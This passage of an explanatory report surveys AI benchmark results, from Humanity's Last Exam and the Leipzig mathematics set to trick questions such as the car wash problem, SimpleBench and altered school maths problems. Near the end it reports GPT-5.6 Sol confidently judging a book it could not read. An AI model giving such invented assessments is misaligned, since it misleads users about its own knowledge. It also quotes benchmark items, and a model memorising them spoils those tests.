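Scores have since risen a long way. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the exam makers' own tests in 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 55.5%, on the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. But these figures come from different tests, as the table shows. The table also includes a score on HLE-Diamond, a later revision of the exam, which Artificial Analysis published in October 2026.

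| Date of result | Model | Score | Questions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Full exam, no tools |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | Full exam, no tools |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 2,158 questions without images |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions, no tools |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |

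Tools matter most because a model that can search the web does not need to remember hummingbird anatomy, and one that can run programs does not need to do long calculations unaided. The makers removed questions that were easy to search for, but they identified them with GPT-4o and Perplexity search models from the exam's early days, so better search systems may find answers that those missed. The video-call company Zoom publishes a competing list, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, and complains that the official ranking leaves tools out. Zoom says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the wrong answer when asked for the current record.

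Even scores without tools depend on how long a model works on each question. Artificial Analysis recorded 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting and 54.4% one step down. The differences could be larger in 2025, when the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and then fell. Models probably write most on the questions they find hardest, so the fall does not prove that longer reasoning hurts.

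Contamination may also cause scores to rise. The makers separately list models released after the exam, since their developers could have seen the questions. Comparing results on the public and private sets would help show how much contamination raises scores.

Still, the rise is too large for any one of these differences to explain. GPT-5 scored about three times as high as o1 on the same exam in the makers' own tests, and Claude Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-5, although on the text-only questions. Newer models can clearly answer many expert questions that the models of 2024 got wrong.

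### The rolling version and HLE-Diamond

The makers expected the exam to stop being useful eventually and announced a successor, HLE-Rolling, which they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. They intended researchers to switch to it once models reached the original exam's noise ceiling, the score above which most of the remaining misses come from faulty answers in the key. Progress is harder to measure on a changing exam, because scores can stay flat while models improve if each new batch contains only questions that the latest models fail. To compare scores across editions, researchers would need anchor questions that stay the same from one edition to the next.

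HLE-Diamond is a smaller, cleaned-up version of HLE with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company gives each model one attempt per question, without tools, and uses another language model to compare each response with the answer key. A model that can't read images receives only the text of the 272 questions that include them, but is still marked on all 1,000 questions. The company's earlier tests left out image questions, and it warns that scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. The difference between 55.5% in August and 68% in October therefore can't be read as two months of progress.

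### The Leipzig set: a looser rule

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 questions in research-level mathematics. A group of 49 mathematicians wrote them in spring 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop in Leipzig, Germany. They used a more lenient rule, under which contributors could submit a question if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly. Each question needed a single answer that was hard to guess, and its solution could not depend on unpublished work.

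The looser rule produced a useful spread of scores from the start. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15, Claude Opus 4.7 13, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 10 and Grok 4.3 6. The rule for written answers in Humanity's Last Exam would have kept only the 41 questions that none of the five models solved. That change alone would have lowered GPT-5.5's score from 44% to zero.

The organizers tested models on the whole set four times. In the rounds with repeated attempts, they counted a question as solved if the model got it right at least once.

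| Date in 2026 | Models or configurations | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

Nine days after the first round, 25 of the 41 unsolved questions had been solved without any new model. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had received 20 attempts at each question instead of one. An outside company, Surge AI, ran these attempts, so different settings may have contributed. But a single failure was clearly weak evidence that a question was beyond a model's ability. In September, every new model failed the same four questions, although weaker models had solved two of them in May with 20 tries.

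The best single-attempt score rose from 44 in May to 91 in September, when GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tied. The September models could search the web and run code, which the organizers had not allowed in May. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without one, though it also ran at a lower effort setting without the interpreter. In that setup, it often used up its allowance on repeated web searches and gave no answer to 16 questions.

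Giving the spring models the same tools might not have made the comparison fairer. In early trials, they did worse when they could run code, because they attempted huge brute-force calculations and ran out of time. Part of the improvement by September came from better choices about when to calculate and when to reason.

The questions, without their answers, had also been public since June, before any of the September models came out. Stump and colleagues expect future scores to rise partly because the research papers behind the questions will enter training data, so they treat the dated series of results, rather than any single score, as their finding. They also conclude that exercises based on published research can no longer adequately test the best models, though they still separate weaker ones. In September, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 41 questions without code execution.

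### SimpleQA: short questions about obscure facts

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), which Wei and colleagues describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, requires almost no reasoning. Its 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each have one answer that should not change over time. The writers saw four responses to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a different question if none was wrong. A second person then answered independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two people agreed.

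A question could enter SimpleQA even if three of the four responses were right, so scores did not start near zero. GPT-4o scored 38.2% and o1-preview 42.7%. Web search made the test much easier. In March 2025, within six months of SimpleQA's release, OpenAI reported 90% for a version of GPT-4o that could look things up.

SimpleQA remained difficult for models working from memory. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google reduced the set to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates and unreliable answers and balancing the topics. In Google's tests that November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on this version and GPT-5.1 scored 34.9%. Both were among the strongest reasoning models of their time, so the gap was probably due more to how many facts each could recall and how readily it guessed than to general ability.

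By late 2026, testers had to renew such collections. Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience, its set of factual questions, from 6,000 to 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. The main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, so a model can't gain by guessing wildly.

### Knowledge, skill and robustness

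Most questions in these exams are hard because of the expertise they require, not their wording. Someone who has never studied bird anatomy would also fail the hummingbird question. A newer model that gets a question right may have learned the fact, become better at the calculation or found the answer with a tool, but it might still fail if someone rephrased the question or added a misleading detail. The car wash problem is different, because a model that misses it already knows what a car wash is.

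The Leipzig organizers even tried to keep out failures of robustness. In their guidelines, they told contributors that a model should not fail merely because of a trivially wrong assumption, such as reading a variable called π as the number. That rule is sensible for a test of mathematical skill, but it excludes the mistakes that trick questions are meant to expose, so a high score on the Leipzig set gives little reason to expect a model to make fewer of them.

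The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could carry out research on its own. Kelly and colleagues go further, arguing that standard tests measure the upper limit of what a model can do and hide its failures on elementary tasks.

The repeated attempts in Leipzig provide some evidence about reliability, which is one part of robustness. GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 tries (pass@20) but only 27 every time (pass^20). For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 44 and one. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that spends more time on each problem, solved 88 questions at least once in three tries and 69 every time. Succeeding three out of three times is easier than succeeding 20 out of 20, so these results don't establish that GPT-5.5 Pro was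 more consistent than GPT-5.5.

Humanity's Last Exam also tests whether models recognize when a question is too hard for them. It asks each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%, and compares this with how often the model is right. The typical gap, called the calibration error, was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o, 83 for o1 and 50 for GPT-5. Some of that improvement follows from higher accuracy. A model that is always 90% sure has a gap of 87 points if it is right 3% of the time, but 65 if it is right 25% of the time. GPT-5 was right about 25% of the time and its gap was 50 points, so it must also have been less confident, although still far too sure of its answers.

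## Trick questions put to many models

A model can do well on an expert exam and still miss a question that needs no expertise. Trick questions test for this. They are usually short and rely on everyday knowledge, so testers can put the same one to dozens of models in an afternoon.

### The car wash question

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The post reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

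Four days later, a software company called Opper published a much larger test. Opper sells access to many developers' models through one service, and its article also promotes its tools for improving their answers. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that the company made 53 models choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 chose to drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five answered correctly every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right.

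Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. Opper used each provider's default settings, which can differ in how much a model reasons before answering, so the test compared settings as well as models. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay said the failures typically came from smaller models or models with extended reasoning switched off.

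The written explanations show that a model could give the right answer for a bad reason. On its first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose to drive, but it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeat runs, it made the same argument but chose to walk every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the car might need to go through the wash but still chose to walk.

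Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgments from large numbers of people, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said they would drive. Over ten runs, seven of the 53 models scored higher than that and 46 scored lower. (Wunderlich gives the number of lower-scoring models as 48, which does not match the article's own results.) The people had no time to think, so 71.5% probably understates how many would answer correctly with a little care.

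### Why most models said "walk"

A count of right answers can't show whether a model took the car into account. Li and colleagues therefore measured how strongly seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaned toward each answer. Such models let researchers read off the probability of every possible next word. After the question, the researchers added the word "Final:" and compared the two answers:

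score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of zero means that the two answers are equally likely. A score of 2.2 means that "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and a score of −2.4 means that "drive" is about eleven times as likely as "walk". Six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favored driving, with an average score of −2.4.

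The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for short distances and driving for long ones. Distance should not matter for the car wash, because the car has to be there. A model that treated this requirement as decisive would score below zero at every distance, and a graph of its scores would be flat.

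In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee shop score did. The need for the car shifted the whole curve toward driving, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points depending on the model, but it did not override the preference for walking short distances. The six models that failed switched to driving only at some distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it had little preference for walking. Even for coffee 10 meters away, its score was only 0.9. The car wash lowered its score by an average of 2.5 points, enough to bring it down to about −1.6. Its answer alone would have suggested that it understood the problem better than the other models did. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the errand was filling a gas tank or replacing a flat tire.

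This method measures the answer a model gives before it writes out any reasoning. A model that reasons at length may correct that answer, so the curves are better evidence of where the mistake starts than of how often users will see it.

### Instructions that change the answer

The instructions given with the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-meter version of the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

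| Instructions given with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert advisor | 0% |
| Advisor role, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 30% |
| Advisor role, plus four reasoning steps | 85% |
| Advisor role, reasoning steps and facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

In the four steps, the model sets out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. In all 17 successful trials with only the role and the steps, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person. The facts alone helped much less, even though they placed the car in the user's driveway.

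In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short instructions, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo placed the steps inside the much longer instructions of an interview-coaching product, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The product's instructions told the model to lead with specifics, which encouraged it to answer before reasoning. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk" and only then worked out that the car had to be there.

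Each experiment tested one model on one question, and neither included a case where walking was the right answer. So Jo's steps may simply have made Claude favor driving, although its descriptions of the task suggest that it noticed the car.

### Testing with the requirement removed

Li and colleagues first measured how widespread the problem was by giving 14 models 142 everyday questions with an unstated requirement. Average accuracy was 84.2%, but it fell to 61.5% when the requirement was that something had to be physically present, as in the car wash question. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading detail became weaker.

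They then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions a few words apart. One pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry, and so reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to both. The main measure is selectivity:

selectivity = P(cautious choice, requirement present) − P(cautious choice, requirement removed)

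The cautious choice is the one the requirement calls for, such as driving. A model that always drives or always walks scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The human judges scored 0.87, although their agreement also decided which scenarios stayed in the set.

In July 2026, ten models scored between 0.41, for Llama 4 Scout, and 0.88, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the requirement applied, which would have put it first on an ordinary test. But it made the cautious choice in 18% of cases where the requirement no longer applied, which dropped it to fourth. GPT-5.4 did so in 31%. All ten models made this mistake more often than the opposite one, so an ordinary test would have overstated how well each model reasoned.

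The models still did worst on questions like the car wash one, where something had to be physically present. They chose correctly 73% of the time on these, compared with 92% to 100% on questions with other requirements. They chose to drive only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car. None of the ten models was from the newer Claude Fable or GPT-6 series.

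CORE-100 also casts doubt on prompting as a fix. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break its goal into steps, which resembles Jo's approach, raised its score by 0.04. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine the most prominent object or place missing, raised DeepSeek R1's rate of unnecessary caution by 31 percentage points but barely changed its caution when the requirement applied.

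Automatic marking can go wrong in the same way. When the researchers gave a GPT-5.4 grader the original requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong. It made no such mistakes when they gave it only the question and the right answer.

### Altered copies of famous questions

Once a question is famous, a model may answer it correctly from memory. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM that people could no longer stump a model with the car wash question because "it's been learned." Altered versions of a question can test whether a model is relying on memory.

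A tester can keep the logic of a question and change the details, as in the tire question or one about a boat that needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore. A model that has learned only the answer "drive" can't reuse it when the choice is between walking and sailing. Another method is to keep the car wash but change the reason for going, such as to buy a gift card. A model repeating the famous answer will still recommend driving. If a model gets the original right and the variants wrong, it has probably learned the answer to that one question and not the principle behind it.

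The comparison works only if the same model is tested on both versions under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its answers to the CORE-100 scenarios in which something had to be present. That does not prove it had memorized the car wash question, because it might have failed the original too.

Misguided Attention is a public collection of prompts that change the logic of well-known puzzles. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it toward one. In the altered version, the five are already dead, so a model that follows the familiar argument recommends killing the only living person on the tracks. Fascendini and colleagues also alter riddles this way and add human answers for comparison. Kelly and colleagues apply the same idea to families of new questions instead of famous ones.

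### SimpleBench

One lucky habit affects a model's score less on a large set of trick questions than on a single question. SimpleBench, the set with the longest record of scores, covers space, time and social situations as well as questions with misleading wording. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, says in its guide *SimpleBench* that the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. Every model answers each question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. The standard prompt tells the model to choose "the most realistic answer", which hints that something may be odd.

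Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. The table gives scores for three developers' models. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from SimpleBench's leaderboard of November 2025, and the 2026 figures come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on September 8 by the browser company Tabbit.

| Developer | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
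| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 17.8% | GPT-5: 56.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 83.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June): 27.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus: 60.0% | Claude Fable 5.1: 86.6% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 27.1% | Gemini 3 Pro: 76.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 82.4% |

Random guessing would score about 17%, so GPT-4o did barely better than chance. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, below chance, which suggests that the tempting wrong options misled it. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. GPT-4o scored below GPT-4 Turbo (25.1%), and GPT-5.1 (53.2%) scored slightly below GPT-5. SimpleBench suggests that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-4o for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.

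Doroshenko, who tracks leaderboards in a newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, at 86.5%, had passed the human average. In November, the introduction on SimpleBench's site still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%. The wide gap of 2024 has closed, but the human baseline comes from only nine people, so a lead of three points doesn't show that models are better than people at such questions.

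The rise is much too large to be an effect of prompting, since scores improved only slightly when the test's makers wrote a special prompt to help models.

### BrainBench and Blind-Spots-Bench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions in 20 groups, each built around one kind of trap, which helps show which traps remain. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 80.3%. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without extended reasoning.

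The two hardest groups of questions had an average score of 40% across eight models. One group contained questions like the car wash problem, and the other contained questions about what a person could see from a particular position. GPT-4o got every question in both groups wrong. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so most of the difficulty does not depend on English wording.

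Extended reasoning raised the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about three points. Tang also reports that it made them worse on some kinds of question, but the evidence is weak. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Each group of five questions would then have 15 answers, and GPT-5.4's drop of 26.7 points on physics questions would be a difference of four answers.

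Every model got the same three questions wrong on every run. Tang interprets these failures as blind spots that the models share, though a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result. Tang did not test people on the set, so the claim that its questions are trivially easy rests on Tang's own judgment.

For Blind-Spots-Bench, students in a graduate AI course at the Swiss university EPFL wrote the questions in October 2025. Each student had to propose five that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, removed duplicates and questions that were too hard for people or too easy for models, which left 235. Nearly half use only text. The others ask about a picture or ask the model to draw one. Later models from the same two developers did much better:

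| Model | Text questions | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |

Santelmo and colleagues conclude that the latest models are significantly more robust than those of late 2025. Some of the rise comes from how the questions were selected, because the students chose ones that the models of late 2025 had failed. But the newer models also improved partly by answering more consistently on questions that older models got right only some of the time. Each model answered every text question four times. GPT-5 got 82.4% right at least once (pass@4), almost 12 points above its average accuracy. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only about 6 points, and it fell from 16.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

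Progress was uneven. No model scored higher than about 57% on questions that involved counting things in a picture. Letting models run code helped some of them but lowered GPT-5.4's text score by 5.3 points. Models often wrote correct programs and then made mistakes when copying the text they were supposed to analyze.

Open-weight models also did worse on the trick questions than closed models with similar scores on an index of ten standard tests. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned models to popular tests, which would make standard scores overstate how robust those models are on less familiar tasks. The researchers did not test people either, so the gap between the models and people is unknown.

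### Questions with a false premise

Some trick questions have no correct answer, and the right response is to say so. In 2022, Hofstadter published a set of absurd questions that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had answered as if they made sense. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, it guessed 2017, according to a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Such answers are a serious problem for anyone who credits the model with understanding. People who know what countries and bridges are can see, without being warned, that the event is impossible. If GPT-3 could supply a date without connecting those two ideas, its fluent answers to sensible questions might not involve much understanding either.

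*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a LessWrong post by the user rictic, argued that GPT-3 had only been playing along with nonsense questions. When rictic told it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about real events, it could often tell the two apart. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* recounts that Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had earlier done much the same by adding similar instructions and two examples to another person's test. It concludes that a success proves a model can do something, but a model that fails may still succeed with a slightly different prompt.

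Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was detecting unusual questions rather than nonsensical ones. If so, it would also reply "yo be real" to a question that was strange but meaningful. The warning also makes the task easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning a model needs strong evidence before treating a question as nonsense. Someone who understands bridges finds that evidence in the question itself, but after a warning, a vague sign of oddness is enough. Rictic's experiment therefore suggests that GPT-3 had some of the ability to detect nonsense but did not use it unprompted, which is still a lack of robustness.

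Later models got better at spotting impossible premises. A commenter on rictic's post wrote that ChatGPT apparently got Hofstadter's examples right, although models of its kind still often made things up. On the five BrainBench questions with a false premise, GPT-4o mini answered correctly 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did so every time.

Models have more difficulty noticing false premises about themselves. For a 2026 test, a tester bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 and apparently never appeared online. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. The question assumes that the model can consult the book. At every reasoning setting, the model gave an opinion without mentioning that it had no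 access to the text. At the highest setting, it called the description "slightly generous" and suggested that Winterbottom exaggerated because he admired Fry.

The tester tried again, asking for humility and no unsupported claims. Only the model at its low setting said that it couldn't see the book, while the others mostly softened their wording. This request may have had less effect than rictic's instructions because it did not offer a specific way to reject the question. One question about one book can't establish how common the problem is, but more reasoning did not solve it here.

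### What does a failure show?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, saw such failures as evidence that the whole approach was flawed. Marcus and Davis (2020) tested GPT-3 on several kinds of everyday reasoning and found serious problems in all of them. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran a limited number of examples for them. Marcus had similarly argued that the knowledge of the previous model, GPT-2, was "superficial and unreliable" despite enormous amounts of data.

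In the best version of this argument, a system trained to continue text learns which words usually follow others without forming a dependable picture of the situation they describe. More training may correct the published examples, but new questions will expose the same weakness, so the argument does not depend on any particular question remaining unsolved. Li and colleagues' distance experiment fits this account well, since the models' answers reflected the common association between short distances and walking even when the goal ruled walking out.

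Alexander thought critics kept underestimating what larger models would do. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander described a recurring cycle. A critic finds a simple task that a new model fails and says it requires true intelligence. A larger model then manages the task, and the critic moves on to a slightly harder one. Alexander retested six of the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and judged that a newer version got four of them clearly right. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) extended the comparison back to GPT-2, which had about a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as GPT-3 and failed many more of the questions.

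Six prompts are a small sample. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) went back to the full set of 157 tests behind their 2020 article. The tests used about 80 different examples, most of them at two settings. The original model had 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses, so it had already succeeded about as often as it failed. The prompts had also been public for two years, and the newer model could have seen them in training.

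Marcus responded to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He also offered a bet, which Alexander quoted, that with unrestricted access to GPT-4, then still unreleased, he and Davis would within a day find many failures in its reasoning about physics, time and cause. This claim differs from the one Alexander tested, because larger models can solve every old example while people continue to find new ones.

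The psychologist Steven Pinker asked in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* whether such models would avoid the blunders of earlier ones. He admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what these models could do, but argued that extending a text is different from grasping what a speaker intends. Danilevsky similarly described the car wash question as a test of whether a model can tell what the user wants.

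Later results have given each side some support. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports correct answers to 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed, and SimpleBench scores have risen to about its human baseline. Yet nearly three years after GPT-4's release, most of the models that Opper tested gave wrong answers to a one-sentence question about a car wash. Such examples show that weaknesses remain, but not how common they are or how long people had to search for them.

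Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports an impression that these failures are getting harder to find, though GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one school mathematics question that people also get wrong. The article suggests that the failures probably matter little in practice, because a model working on a longer task would often catch its own mistake. Jo's experiments only partly support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, but that question nearly gave away the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the problem without a hint in the response that opened with "Short answer: Walk", but only after giving the wrong answer.

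## Families of near-identical questions and repeated runs

In Opper's ten repeat runs of the car wash question, GPT-5 chose to drive seven times and walk three times. A tester who asked only once would have recorded a success or a failure, and either would have been misleading. Researchers therefore ask each question several times and use families of near-identical questions to see how much a model's success depends on the wording.

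### Pass@k and pass^k

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, and four of those runs are picked at random, the chance that at least one is correct (pass@4) is 1, but the chance that all four are correct (pass^4) is only 0.33. Both measures can be used with any number of runs, k. When k is 1, both equal the usual accuracy, here 0.83. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k suits work that someone can check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests, because one success is enough, while pass^k suits answers that people will use unchecked.

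Six attempts give only a rough estimate for each question, since a second wrong answer would lower pass^4 from 0.33 to 0.07. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the estimate much steadier.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school word problems that require only basic arithmetic. Models were scoring well on it by 2024, but the problems were public and could have entered their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A program then generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave 50 sets of 100. The researchers read ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

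The scores of 25 models varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Google's small Gemma2-9B model and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce gaps that large, although Mirzadeh and colleagues took the variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

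For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of the range for the altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which left them close to the original. Contamination would explain this pattern, since a model that has seen a problem may remember its numbers. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test.

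Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added a remark that sounded relevant but changed nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly worse. Showing eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark did not help most models. Jia and Liang had found a similar weakness in 2017 using misleading sentences.

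The researchers also made problems longer, for example by adding a second price cut and then a discount to a question about the cost of a phone call. Scores fell with each addition. This is weaker evidence about robustness, because the longer problems were harder.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

In their paper *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used one short puzzle: if Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers made four versions with different numbers and ran GPT-4 on each version 60 times with each of several sets of instructions.

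GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Its answers were fairly predictable once the numbers were known, though its 48% average alone would have suggested guessing. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, and most other models scored well below 40%. On the versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was wrong, so asking many times and taking a vote would not have helped.

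The researchers asked control questions about the same kind of family: how many siblings Alice had, how many brothers her sister had, or how many girls there were. Models did well on all of these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore add the numbers and follow the family relationships, but they could not reliably combine those steps in the original puzzle.

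In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), the journal version of the paper, Nezhurina and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the month after the puzzle became public. It answered the original almost perfectly and also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice, but it did much worse on an unpublished version that involved both of them. The researchers suspected contamination, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle to see whether this could have the same effect. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that puzzle, but it still failed the one with both children. The experiment shows that contamination can produce such a pattern, though not that it did so in Claude.

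Reasoning models did better, but their scores were still uneven. On a version of the puzzle about friends, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8%, but it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on three variants of the puzzle, with only small differences between versions. The questions lack variety, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that does badly on them could still be robust elsewhere.

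### Later models on reworded mathematics

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) tested later open-weight models, including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek models, on altered problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection. The alterations preserved the logic of the problems, but every model's accuracy still dropped substantially.

High consistency on easy questions seems to be a poor guide to consistency on hard ones. *FormInv* (2026) reports a test of nine models on equivalent wordings of mathematical theorems. On an easier set, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, the more accurate models were also much more consistent across wordings. That relationship did not hold once harder theorems were included. On 100 of these, accuracy ranged from 38% to 81% and every model scored at least 17% on the study's measure of inconsistency. The two reasoning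 models, DeepSeek R1 (17.3%) and o4-mini (17.6%), were the most consistent, although reasoning had made no systematic difference on the easier theorems.

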